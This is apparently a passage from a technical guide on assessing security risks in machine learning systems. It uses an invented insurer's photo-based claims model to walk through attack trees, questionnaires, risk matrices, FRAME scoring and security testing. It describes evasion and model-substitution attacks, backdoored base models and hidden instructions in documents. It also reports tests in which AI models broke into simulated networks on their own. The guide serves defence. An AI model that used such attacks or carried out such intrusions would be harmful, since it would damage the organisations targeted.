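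*COTTAGE* (Yamamoto, Oya and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for ordinary software that automatically generates attack trees, with matching defences, from two public catalogues of attacks and software weaknesses. Six security novices used the tool and produced analyses comparable to an expert's. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and machine learning has no equally mature catalogue of weaknesses for such a tool to use.

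ASRA-Q deals with whether an attack is possible. To rank the risks, the team also needs to know how much damage an attack would do. *On the Risk Assessment Method against ML-specific Attacks for ML system developers* (Yajima, Inui and colleagues, 2023) adds a method for estimating this. In the paper's trial, several assessors finished quickly and reached almost the same results. This is an advantage over open discussion, in which the outcome may depend on who attends. But the assessors could still all be wrong in the same way, since they answer the same questions and would all miss anything those questions overlook.

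### An attack tree for an altered photo

An expert might draw a tree for the insurer in which the attacker's goal is to get the insurer to pay a false claim based on an altered photo.

- The insurer pays the false claim (OR)
  - The fraudster experiments on the insurer's model (AND)
    - He can submit many versions of a photo.
    - He can see the cost estimate for each version.
  - The fraudster experiments on a substitute (AND)
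    - He has a substitute model.
    - The attack transfers, meaning that a photo that fools the substitute also fools the insurer's model.

If Q stands for repeated queries, V for a visible estimate, S for a substitute and T for transfer, the attack is possible when

(Q AND V) OR (S AND T).

The expert then turns each condition into a question that a developer can answer by looking something up or running a test. "Is the model vulnerable to evasion?" would be a poor question, because answering it takes security expertise the developer lacks.

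| Condition | Question for the developers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries (Q) | Can a customer upload several versions of a photo before filing a claim? | Yes |
| Visible estimate (V) | Does the app show the estimate before the customer files the claim? | Yes |
| Substitute model (S) | Could an outsider download your base model or train a similar one? | Yes |
| Transfer (T) | Do altered photos that fool such a model also fool yours? | Yes, in a test |

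With these answers, both branches are open. Suppose the team now hides the estimate until the customer has filed the claim. V becomes "no", so the fraudster can no longer compare versions for free, and the first branch closes. (The payment still reveals one estimate per claim, so the insurer also has to notice a customer who files claim after claim for the same dent.)

The second branch stays open. Hiding the estimate makes it harder to copy the model through the app, but the fraudster can still download the same public base model and train it on photos of damaged cars with known repair prices. He can then prepare the photo at home and upload it once. The formula is now S AND T, and both are still true. A team that saw only the first branch would have thought the problem was solved.

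The tree also helps the team choose where to put a protection. A limit on uploads would again affect only the first branch. To block the second, the team would have to keep the fraudster from getting a useful substitute or stop the attack from transferring, and both are difficult. A review by an adjuster would cover both branches, because both end in an automatic payment. If she checks a random tenth of small claims, she will see some of the altered photos however the fraudster made them, although some changes may be too small for her to notice.

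### Trees with measured error rates

Yes/no answers are crude. An attack that transfers for three photos in a hundred gets the same "yes" as one that transfers every time. Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, put numbers into the tree instead. They list known ways of altering an image, group them into scenarios according to what the attacker needs, and convert each scenario into a branch by a fixed pattern. The tree keeps the machine learning part of an attack separate from conventional steps such as gaining access to a camera. They calculate the probability of a successful attack from the bottom up:

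1. For each way of altering an image, they measure how often it fools the model and multiply this error rate by a figure for how easy the method is to use.
2. They take the highest result in the scenario, on the assumption that the attacker picks the best method.
3. They multiply it by the probability of every conventional step, because all of those steps must succeed.
4. Further up, they multiply each branch by a weight for how often attackers would choose it, and add the branches together.

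In an invented case at the insurer, one method fools the model on 60% of test photos and scores 0.9 for ease of use. Multiplying the two gives 0.54. The fraudster also needs two conventional steps with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, so the scenario's probability is 0.54 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0027. If attackers choose this route 60% of the time, it adds 0.00162 to the total.

The tree also shows the smallest number of queries that an attacker without inside knowledge of the model needs. The team adds up the queries in each scenario and takes the lowest total. A developer can use that number to set a query limit.

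Yamaguchi and Aoki tried the method on three image-recognition systems, for road signs, pneumonia in chest X-rays and clothing, with 50 test images. The road sign tree had seven scenarios and 68 nodes, even though they built it from only four attack methods. They also compared protections for the clothing system.

| Protection | Computed probability of attack | Compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
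| None | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | |
| Adversarial training (training on altered images so that the model resists them) | 1.58 × 10⁻³ | About 1.5 times as high |
| Making a substitute model harder to train | 1.04 × 10⁻³ | Almost the same |
| Making it harder to gain query access | 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ | About half |
| Query limit | 2.79 × 10⁻⁵ | About 1/37 |
| Adversarial training and query limit | 1.31 × 10⁻⁵ | About 1/80 |

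The most surprising result is that adversarial training raised the total. It reduced the error rate of most attacks through a substitute to zero and stopped attackers with full knowledge of the model. But one direct-query method became more successful, and Yamaguchi and Aoki had given direct queries the largest weight. Adversarial training became useful once a query limit restricted those queries. A team that tests one protection at a time could miss such a combination.

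The totals are less reliable. The researchers measured the error rates, but they chose the weights themselves and assigned probabilities of 0.01 to 0.1 to the conventional steps. Making access harder halved the result because they had halved the probability of gaining access. The query limit did so well because they assigned zero probability to any attack that needed more queries than the limit allowed. In practice, a fraudster who needs 100 queries and faces a limit of 50 per account may open more accounts. Adversarial training might even have counted as an improvement if they had given direct queries a smaller weight.

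The yes/no tree is the better starting point for the insurer because nobody there knows how often fraudsters build substitute models. The team could later add measured error rates and use them to compare protections on the same model. It should not present 0.00162 to the managers as the chance of an attack.

### Self-assessment tools now on offer

Several organisations publish questionnaires that a team can use without preparing its own attack trees. They differ in whether they cover the system's design or the organisation's practices, and in how much feedback the user receives.

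The security company F-Secure created its questionnaire partly because few people understand both security and machine learning, according to *A security self-assessment questionnaire for machine learning-based systems* (Patel, 2021). It divided the questions by role. Managers, legal staff or risk officers answer the 15 questions in *Risk and Impact Assessments*. Data scientists and engineers answer the 24 in *Attack surface and vulnerabilities of the ML system*, eight of which concern the collection of training data. A third set, *Security of the Machine Learning System*, has 16 questions about security tests and defences. This division makes sense because a data scientist at the insurer can describe the training data but may not know how much fraud the company could absorb. The questions include hints about possible protections, but F-Secure also wanted the answers for its own research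 and promised respondents a report on general trends.

Google launched its *Risk Self Assessment* questionnaire in October 2024. Adkins and Venables (2024), in *SAIF Risk Assessment*, describe it as a tool for AI developers and organisations. SAIF is Google's Secure AI Framework. The questionnaire has 13 questions, several of them specific to generative AI. The resulting report sorts 15 risks, from data poisoning to unintended actions by an agent, into relevant and mitigated ones, and lists controls for many of them.

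Most of Google's questions concern the organisation's practices, for example whether it has a complete inventory of its models and datasets. Such questions are quick to answer but leave much to the reader's judgment. The question of whether the organisation does adversarial testing and training applies to five of the 15 risks and is the only question for evasion. The insurer's team could answer "yes" after one afternoon of tests. For copying a model, the only question is whether the organisation protects its systems against large-scale malicious queries. A team with an upload limit could again answer "yes" without being prompted to consider the visible estimate or the public base model. Google presents the tool as a way to start conversations and guide further research, and it works better for that than as evidence at a gate.

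The newest of these tools is the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* from the research institute RAND (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026). It combines a guide for developers, security experts and policy professionals with a tool that recommends controls based on the user's answers. It covers AI systems of any type and assigns safeguards to each phase from design to operation.

| Method or tool | What the user answers | What the user gets |
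|---|---|---|
| ASRA-Q | Yes/no questions about the conditions for each attack | An assessment based on the experts' attack trees |
| F-Secure | 55 questions in three sets for different roles | Hints at protections; a report on general trends |
| Google | 13 questions, mostly about the organisation's practices | 15 risks, relevant or mitigated, with controls |
| RAND | Questions about the user's own AI system | Tailored advice on controls, with a guide to each phase |

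*FRAME* (2025), a scoring method, also begins with a questionnaire for system owners who may know nothing about attacks. In Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' comparison of threat modelling methods, the company's developers asked for this kind of checklist.

All these tools depend on honest and informed answers. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a way to reduce that dependence. The framework turns the links between attacks and protections in MITRE ATLAS into fixed rules, which a program applies to evidence in a project's code repository. The same evidence always produces the same result, so an auditor can repeat the assessment. The framework has been tried on five open-source projects. At the insurer, such a program could confirm that the code contains an upload limit without relying on a developer's answer, but it could not determine from the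 code whether a garage inflates its bills.

### Answers that are still guesses

Yajima and colleagues intended their combined method for the planning and design phase, when the team knows least about the final system. The insurer has no app during the prototype phase, so a developer's "no" to the question about a visible estimate means only that nobody has mentioned one. A month later, a designer adds a preview of the estimate because customers like to know what they will receive. The answer is now "yes", and the first branch of the tree is open, although nobody has made a decision about security.

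A form that accepts only "yes" and "no" encourages such guesses. The team should allow two more answers. "Not yet decided" means someone still has to make a choice, as with the preview. "Not known" means there is an answer but nobody has checked it, as with transfer before the test. A manager can settle the first kind in a meeting, but the second requires a measurement or an enquiry.

The team can still evaluate the tree by working through the formula twice, first with every open answer set to "yes" and then with every one set to "no". If the result is the same both times, the open answers do not affect whether this attack is possible. Suppose the insurer's team knows that customers can upload many versions and that the base model is public, but has neither decided on the preview nor tested transfer. The attack is possible if both open answers are "yes" and impossible if both are "no", so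 the team has to settle them. If the test then shows that attacks do transfer, the attack is possible with or without the preview. The managers then know, before anyone designs the app, that hiding the estimate will not be enough to prevent the attack.

Each answer also needs a reason and a review date. Part of the insurer's record might look like this in the third month of the prototype phase.

| Question | Answer and reason | Who settles it | When to return to it |
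|---|---|---|---|
| Does the app show the estimate before the customer files? | Not yet decided | Product manager | When she approves the app's screens |
| Do photos that fool the public base model also fool ours? | Not known; no test so far | Data scientist | After the first test and after any change of model |
| Can a customer upload several versions of a photo? | Probably yes; a guess, since there is no app | App developer | When the first version of the app works |
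| Do customers' new photos enter the training data? | No; the team uses only past claims | Data engineer | Before the live trial |

The last row has a firm answer but still needs a date, because the live trial may change it. At the gate into main development, the team should count every open answer as "yes", so that a project can't pass by leaving awkward questions open. If the product manager wants a better result, she can decide against the preview and record that as a requirement for the app.

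Takahashi, Yamaguchi and Ishikawa's method, MLRAT, also analyses risks in two stages, one before training and one after. Their 2023 report on the second stage considers how each person involved should judge the resulting risk values. This suits the insurer, where a data scientist and a claims manager may interpret the same result very differently.

Having two people answer independently is also worthwhile. If a data scientist says customers cannot query the model and the app developer says they can, the data scientist may have been thinking of a public API and forgotten the upload page. Discussing the few answers that differ takes less time than a second full assessment.

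### Attacks missing from the tree

The two branches of the insurer's attack tree cover only attackers who experiment on a model, so the tree leaves out a customer who paints a crude dent into a photo or uploads a picture of somebody else's car. If the team blocked the attacks on both branches, the form would show no remaining problem, even though the simplest fraud would still work.

Morikawa and colleagues' trees are manageable because they cover only machine learning, but developers who answer only those questions will also not consider a leaked storage key or an open notebook server. F-Secure's third questionnaire likewise assumes that ordinary security measures are already in place. The trees also become outdated. If the insurer switched to a language model that reads garages' cost estimates, a tree from 2023 for an image model would contain no question about instructions hidden in the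 small print.

Questions about the context of use are also hard to prepare in advance. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concludes that threat modelling should always account for a system's specific setting, and recommends considering concrete consequences such as financial loss or leaks of business information. A general questionnaire cannot include the insurer's €1,500 limit, so someone at the insurer has to add questions about it.

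A language model can help with the search for gaps, but it has a similar weakness. In a study of forestry vehicles, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), seven participants thought that parts of a generated assessment, including the attack tree, could appear in a real one. Nine pointed out missing information. For instance, the tree referred to unauthorised users in general instead of an attacker with a reason to target that system. Nine participants found it useful to have the model criticise an existing assessment. The insurer could likewise give a model the finished tree and the map of the pipelines and ask for other routes to the same goal. Newer models may produce less generic output, but none can take account of the four garages that the insurer dropped for overcharging unless the team mentions them.

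The team should therefore put the date and scope of the tree at the top of the form and end with an open question about how else someone could get a false claim paid. The developers, the adjuster and the fraud department should all answer it. Every credible new answer becomes a branch with its own conditions and yes/no questions, starting with the painted dent. If nobody on the team can work out the conditions for a new attack, doing so is a good use of the few hours of expert time a small project can afford.

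## Scoring and ranking the risks

At the gate into main development, the insurer's team has a map of the pipelines, a list of threats and a set of answered questions. It must now decide which threats to address first. Most ranking methods combine the likelihood of an attack with the damage it would do. Some need only a coloured table and an hour's meeting, while others use formulas to turn dozens of answers into a score.

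### The likelihood-by-impact matrix

A risk matrix is a table with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of impact along the other. The team places each threat in a cell and reads off its priority. The insurer could use this one:

| Chance within a year | Loss under €10,000 | €10,000 to €100,000 | Over €100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
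| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

The method is quick and anyone can follow it. It also exposes disagreements, for example when the adjuster thinks a fraud is common and the data scientist thinks it is rare. But each cell covers a wide range. The table below compares three invented threats by expected loss, the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage.

| Threat | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Rating in the matrix |
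|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | €12,000 | €1,440 | Medium |
| B | 45% | €90,000 | €40,500 | Medium |
| C | 9% | €95,000 | €8,550 | Low |

B is 28 times as large as A but gets the same rating. C is almost six times as large as A but gets a lower rating.

The risk analyst Tony Cox studied these errors mathematically in 2008. The blog Eight to Late (2009) goes through his proof and explains that wrong rankings become more frequent when the likely threats are mild and the severe ones are rare. A random order can then be better than the matrix. The insurer's list is much like this, since small frauds are common and a leak of the whole archive is rare. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) includes a passage from Cox saying that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer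 than one in ten.

Many teams use words such as "likely" and "severe" in place of percentages and euros. The same post cites research by Budescu and colleagues, who found that people interpret such words very differently even when given written guidelines. Other teams rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings, which causes a different error. Suppose each level stands for a chance or a loss five times as large as the level below. A threat with likelihood 5 and impact 1 then has the same expected loss as one with 3 and 3, but the products are 5 and 9. The team should add the levels on a scale like this.

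The layout matters too. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a redesigned matrix whose cells grow as the risk increases. Even with this improved design, members of the public who used it to compare risks answered only 11 of 18 questions correctly. A matrix is good enough to separate obvious emergencies from trivial problems, but the insurer should not use it to choose between two threats in neighbouring cells.

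### From a weighted sum to a score for each attack

In *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) proposed a more detailed score. An organisation rates how well it has implemented protections for its data, its models and their surroundings. It weights the ratings by the importance of the task and the assets, then adds them up into separate scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability. These scores describe the organisation's overall defences but do not rank attacks, and strong results in one area can partly hide a missing protection in another.

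In August 2025, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University published *FRAME*, which scores each attack from 0 to 10. It multiplies the ratings of the conditions an attack needs, so one impossible condition rules the attack out. The project team fills in a questionnaire, and a program calculates the scores.

1. **Questionnaire.** The team answers 33 questions about one type of attacker, such as a customer. Eleven questions ask how severe different kinds of harm would be, 18 concern conditions that help or hinder an attack, and four describe the model and its data. A language model first rewords the questions to suit the system. The program converts the answers about harm and conditions into numbers between 0 and 1.
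2. **Feasibility.** A table prepared with experts lists the conditions that matter for each attack, for example whether the attacker can alter training data or see the model's output. The program multiplies the numbers for these conditions. It then multiplies the result by the ease of a digital attack and, separately, by the ease of a physical one. At the insurer, editing the photo file would be digital and putting a sticker on the car before taking the photo would be physical.
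3. **Normalisation.** The program takes the logarithm of each result and rescales the list so that the easiest attack gets 1 and the hardest gets 0.
4. **Success rate.** The program looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments.
5. **Likelihood.** For each route, it multiplies normalised feasibility by the success rate. It then combines the two routes.
6. **Impact.** It combines the severities of all the kinds of harm that the attack can cause, and multiplies the result by the likelihood and by 10.

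If F is the feasibility from step 2 for one route, the normalised feasibility N is

N = (log(F + ε) − min) / (max − min)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(F + ε) among all attacks on the list. With R for the success rate, the letters d and p for the digital and physical routes, and s₁, s₂ and so on for the severities, the remaining steps are

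L = 1 − (1 − N_d × R_d) × (1 − N_p × R_p)

I = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

S = 10 × L × I

### One calculation for an altered photo

Suppose the digital route for an altered photo has a normalised feasibility of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.7, so its likelihood is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. For the physical route, the values are 0.3 and 0.4, so the likelihood is 0.12. The chance that both routes fail is 0.58 × 0.88 = 0.51, so the combined likelihood is 0.49.

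The attack causes two kinds of harm, with severities of 0.5 and 0.6. The impact is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the score is 10 × 0.49 × 0.8 = 3.9.

The result is an index for sorting attacks. It does not mean the insurer has a 39% chance of suffering the attack, because normalised feasibility is not a probability. The combined likelihood also assumes that the two routes fail independently. If the model resists edited files, it may resist stickers for the same reason, and the combined figure should then be closer to 0.42.

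Multiplying the conditions also makes the feasibility depend on how finely an expert splits them. If she lists "can submit photos" as one condition with a value of 0.7, it lowers the feasibility to 70%. If she splits it into "can open an account" and "can upload a file", each with a value of 0.7, they lower the feasibility to 49%, even though the attack is no harder.

### A misprint in the impact formula

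*FRAME* gives the impact formula as the product (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) and so on, without subtracting it from 1 as the formula above does. With severities of 0.5 and 0.6, the printed version gives an impact of 0.2, and the score for the altered photo falls from 3.9 to 1.0. With that version, a catastrophic harm with a severity of 1 would reduce the score to zero.

According to the accompanying text, impact grows with both the number of harms and their severity, so the formula must have been meant to be one minus the product. The program used for the paper also seems to use the correct version, because the attacks that worried one system's owners most received the highest scores in the published results. The paper's submission history lists only the version of 24 August 2025, so the printed formula does not seem to have been corrected. Anyone who builds a spreadsheet from it will rank harmless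 attacks too high.

### Scores that depend on the rest of the list

Normalisation causes a more serious problem, because it makes each attack's score depend on the other attacks. The table below uses three invented attacks and covers only the digital route. In the first case, the team has no protection. In the second, it makes attack A ten times harder. In the third, it leaves A unchanged but adds an impossible attack to the list, with ε set at one millionth.

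| Attack | Feasibility before normalisation | Normalised | After A becomes ten times harder | With an impossible attack on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

The team's protection doesn't change A's value, because A is still among the easiest attacks. B's value doubles, although B itself hasn't changed. In the third case, C goes from no risk to a substantial risk because somebody added an attack that cannot happen.

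The insurer therefore cannot conclude that the model has become safer because its score fell from 3.9 for the March prototype to 3.1 for the June prototype. To make a valid comparison, it could keep the minimum and maximum from March or compare the feasibilities from before normalisation. Scores for different systems have the same problem. Shapira and colleagues suggest merging the lists for several models into one, ordered by score, but this would work only if all the scores were calculated with the same minimum and maximum.

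The two routes also have separate scales, so the easiest physical attack gets 1 even if every physical attack is much harder than every digital one. If physical attacks are impossible, all their values are the same and the formula divides zero by zero, so a program has to handle this case separately.

### Success rates from published attacks

The success rates come from papers published since 2010 in prominent journals and conferences. A language model, GPT-4o, extracted the type of attack, the model under attack and the success rate from each paper. The researchers checked 50 randomly selected records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8, so a fair number of entries are probably wrong.

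If the collection contains attacks of the right type on the same kind of system, the program uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the criteria step by step and gives closer matches more weight. For example, the collection may have no attacks on models that estimate repair costs. Suppose attacks on other models that estimate a number from a photo succeeded 80% of the time, and attacks on image models in general succeeded 40% of the time. If the closer group has three times the weight, the estimated success rate is (3 × 0.8 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.7.

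This is better than a guess, but the research literature is a biased sample. Researchers seldom publish attacks that fail, and they usually test models that have no fraud department behind them. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so the insurer would find more evidence than a bank with a text model. More than 80% of the records concern wrong outputs and only 4% concern attacks that slow or disable a system, so estimates for these attacks rest on much less evidence.

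A reported success rate may also use a definition of success that doesn't fit the project. In an experiment with an image classifier, any wrong answer may count as a success. Someone defrauding the insurer has a narrower target, because the estimate must be too high but still under €1,500. A test on the insurer's own model would give a more relevant rate, and the team should use that rate as soon as it is available.

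The program has special rules to remove attacks that the multiplication would wrongly leave in the list. For example, if users see only a final decision, it assigns zero to attacks that need full access or numerical scores. The experts who reviewed *FRAME* wanted a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring may catch one that needs thousands. Without that question, a limit on uploads has no direct effect on the score.

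### The evaluation on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six systems used by different organisations. One scores product reviews on a shopping platform, and the others detect malware in email, direct traffic in mobile networks, rank images by quality, steer satellite beams and judge whether products are relevant. People who worked closely with each system filled in the questionnaire, then saw which attacks the method listed as most serious and said whether they agreed. Three experts in attacks on machine learning discussed each case and completed a joint questionnaire.

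The experts rated the overall accuracy of the rankings 9 out of 10 on average. For individual attacks, they rated the accuracy of the score 9.2 and its relevance 8.9. The owners also agreed with the rankings. Priorities varied plausibly between systems. Privacy ranked unusually high for the email system because of legal requirements and sensitive data, while attacks on availability mattered more for the satellites.

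The review-scoring system is described in the most detail. The attacker poses as a buyer and can submit reviews. The researchers recalculated the scores as if the owners had used adversarial training.

| Attack | Original score | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Submit variants of a review and keep those that rank high | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Prepare a misleading review on a substitute model | 5.593 | 1.678 |
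| Refine reviews that slow the system, using its response times | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Prepare slow reviews on a substitute model | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Copy the model | 2.682 | 2.682 |

The names here follow the paper's text. In a chart of the original results, the attacks that slow the system have the two highest scores, which contradicts both the text and the chart of the recalculated scores. The owners considered manipulated reviews the greatest danger because they mislead buyers and harm sellers. They worried less about slowdowns, which users or administrators would soon notice. The experts rated the overall accuracy for this system at 9 out of 10 as well.

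These results are encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. The experts saw the ranking before they judged it, and people tend to accept a reasonable list when they are shown one. They also answered as a group, so the study has one joint opinion per system instead of three independent ones. The owners judged a list that came from their own answers. Nobody compared the method with an alternative, not even a simple matrix, so the ratings do not show whether the formulas add anything.

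In a stricter test, each expert would rank the attacks before seeing any scores. The researchers could then measure how closely the experts agreed with one another and with the program. They could also include a deliberately wrong ranking to see whether the experts noticed.

### A protection counted twice

The program recalculates a score after adversarial training by multiplying the old score by the attack's new success rate. In the review-scoring case that rate is 30%, so 5.984 becomes 1.795. But the old score already includes the old success rate, which the new rate should replace. If adversarial training had no effect and an attack still succeeded 60% of the time, the formula would cut its score by 40%.

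For the insurer's altered photo, suppose training reduces the success of the digital route from 0.7 to 0.3. The digital likelihood is then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Combining this with 0.12 for the physical route gives 0.28, and a new score of 2.2. The shortcut gives 3.9 × 0.3 = 1.2, which makes the protection look much better than it is. The shortcut also lowers the likelihood of the physical route, although the team may not have trained the model on photos of cars with stickers.

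The error may have changed the ranking of risks for the review-scoring system. That system has no physical route, so its score is 10 times the product of feasibility, success rate and impact. None of these can exceed 1, so the old success rate for the top attack, manipulating reviews, was at least 60%. With a rate of 30% instead, the new score would be between 1.8 and 3.0. If the old rate was below 63%, manipulating reviews would still have been the greatest risk after the training, ahead of the slowdown at 2.849, but it is fourth in the published list.

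The recalculation also keeps the old score for every attack that adversarial training does not address. This can be wrong. In Yamaguchi and Aoki's experiment with clothing images, one direct-query attack became more successful after adversarial training. After adding a protection, the insurer should measure the success rates again and redo the whole calculation with them.

### Likelihood estimates that age

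Every likelihood estimate depends on how much skill, time and money the team assumes an attacker needs. Breier and colleagues distinguish recreational attackers with few technical resources, activists, organised criminals and state-sponsored groups with almost unlimited means. A team might rate an attack as unlikely because only the last two groups could carry it out, but in 2026 such ratings went out of date within months.

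The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test on a small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

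| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive wrote that he had expected it to hold much longer. The cost of a break-in fell by about 60% from one version of the model to the next.

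The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models ran without their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had already reported a more cautious result for GPT-6 Astra, which found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two tests used different targets, so a team should not treat either result as the probability of a break-in at its own company.

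Safeguards on commercial models give defenders only limited time. According to The Decoder, AISI found in the summer that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the best closed models of four months earlier at a fraction of the cost. It was unclear at the time whether they would catch up with the large gains of April. Criminals already use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at lower cost. When AISI published its results in December, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

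An attacker's ability is also a weaker guide to risk than it used to be. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed real attacks in which people had used AI, and found patterns that challenge the assumption that technical sophistication, or the number of techniques an attacker uses, shows how dangerous the attacker is.

For the insurer, AISI's result matters most for conventional break-ins. If the team rated the theft of the photo archive or the replacement of a file in the model store as unlikely because either would take a skilled intruder several weeks, the team should raise that rating. The result provides little evidence about edited photos, because AISI did not test attacks on image models. Agents could plausibly help a fraudster try many variants, but the team would need separate evidence to judge how much they would help.

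*FRAME* can only partly keep up with change. Its collection of published attacks is designed so that a program can add new papers regularly. But the answers to questions such as "how easy is it for the attacker to build a similar dataset?" don't change until someone updates them, and published success rates lag behind what attackers can do.

Some parts of a risk estimate stay accurate longer than others. Whether customers can see the claim estimate before filing changes only if the insurer changes its design, but the skill and money that an attack requires can change at any time without the insurer noticing. The team should therefore record its assumptions about skill and money separately, with a date and the evidence behind them. It can also repeat the ranking assuming every attacker is highly skilled. If a threat then moves to the top, it ranked lower before because the team assumed attackers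 were less skilled, which may not stay true for long.

### When a ranking with reasons is better

A score is useful when there are too many threats for people to compare directly, as with the dozens of attack variants in *FRAME*. It also helps when a team is comparing protections for one model and has measured most of the inputs. Neither usually applies in the prototype phase. The insurer has five main threats and very few measurements. Scores of 2.849 and 2.737 would appear to separate two threats, but the difference may come from a developer who ticked "medium" when she could have ticked "hard".

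If the managers need a number for the budget, a range of losses reflects the team's uncertainty better than a single score. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo simulation for this. A program draws a likelihood and a loss at random from ranges that the team considers plausible, repeats this many times and shows how the results are distributed. If the insurer puts the chance of an organised photo fraud at 10% to 30% a year and the loss at €20,000 to €560,000, the expected annual loss is between €2,000 and €168,000. The managers can see from the width of this range how little the team knows and which estimate is worth improving.

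For a short list, the team can compare threats in pairs. For each pair, it asks which threat it would remove if it could remove only one. Five threats need at most ten such comparisons. Two people should do this separately and then discuss the pairs on which they disagree. Just before automatic payments begin, the result might look like this:

| Rank | Threat | Reason | What would change its place |
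|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edited photos | Every customer can try; the preview helps; a group could collect €560,000 with 400 claims | No preview, a daily payment limit, and an adjuster who checks a sample |
| 2 | Leaked photos | The harm to customers is permanent, and break-ins have become cheaper | Earlier deletion of old photos; evidence from a test of the network |
| 3 | Payments reused as labels | Each successful fraud can distort later estimates | Training only on claims with an independent bill |
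| 4 | Inflated bills | Garages have a motive, but the insurer knows them and can compare their prices | One garage supplying a large share of the training data |
| 5 | Backdoored base model | The publisher and a fraudster would have to work together | A base model from an unknown publisher; signs that someone replaced the file |

Someone who disagrees with this table can challenge a specific reason, which is much harder to do with a score of 3.9. For example, the adjuster might know that two of the garages have the same owner and together supply a third of the bills. That would move the fourth threat up without any new calculation.

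The team need not address the risks in ranked order. It can deal with the third threat on the first morning, because removing claims that lack an independent bill from the training data takes only a few lines of code. Protecting the archive may take months, so the team should start on it early even though another threat ranks higher.

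## Testing for security inside the evaluation loop

The insurer ranked edited photos as the top threat, but its model changes every few days. If an expert attacks the March model by hand, her results may no longer apply in April. The team therefore needs a test for each important threat that it can repeat on every new model, alongside the accuracy tests.

### Turning a threat into a test

To turn a threat such as "a customer edits a photo to get a higher payment" into a test, the team has to decide which edits to try, what the attacker knows, how many attempts he gets, what counts as a success and how many successes it will accept.

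| Choice | The insurer's decision |
|---|---|
| Attack | Small pixel changes to photos of real damage from 300 claims |
| Attacker's knowledge | He has the public base model and the app, but not the insurer's trained model |
| Attacker's budget | 50 versions of each photo |
| Measure | Share of claims in which at least one version raises the estimate by €200 or more and keeps it under €1,500 |
| Pass mark | At most 1% of claims |

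The managers should base the pass mark on the money at stake. Suppose they expect 2,000 attempts a year, with an average gain of €500 per successful attempt. The insurer would lose €100,000 a year at a success rate of 10%, and €10,000 at 1%. The number of attempts is a guess and would rise if a trick became widely known, so the managers should set a strict mark.

They should also set it before they see any results, or they may choose one that their favourite model happens to meet. If no model meets it, the team may have to change the system instead, for example by hiding the preview or sending more claims to an adjuster.

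The team needs to consider this result together with the model's accuracy. A model that estimates €900 for every car would be unaffected by edited photos, but it would be useless. Painted dents and photos of other people's cars need separate tests.

### What to run in every round

How long a test takes depends mainly on how many times it has to run the model. An attack that needs one calculation per photo takes seconds to run on 300 photos. An attacker who sees only the model's estimates might need 1,000 tries per photo, or 300,000 in total, which would take over three hours at 40 milliseconds each. Poisoning takes the longest to test because the team has to train a new model on the altered data each time.

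| When | Tests at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Every round | A stored set of altered photos; a one-step attack on 300 photos; a search for duplicate photos and unusual bills in new data |
| Overnight, for any model that may replace the current one | An attack in many small steps; photos prepared on the public base model; a membership inference test |
| At a gate, or after a change of data source, base model or interface | Training runs with deliberately inflated bills; an attack designed around the current protections; people who try to cheat the real app; the final test on unused photos |

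The tests in the first row mostly show whether an old weakness has returned, and they provide little information about new attacks. They are worth running because a change that improves accuracy can undo a protection without anyone noticing.

### The pedestrian-detection experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the pedestrian detector from their threat analysis. They used CityPersons, a public collection of street photos from 27 cities with a box marking each pedestrian. It has 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation. They tried one attack on the training data and two on the finished model.

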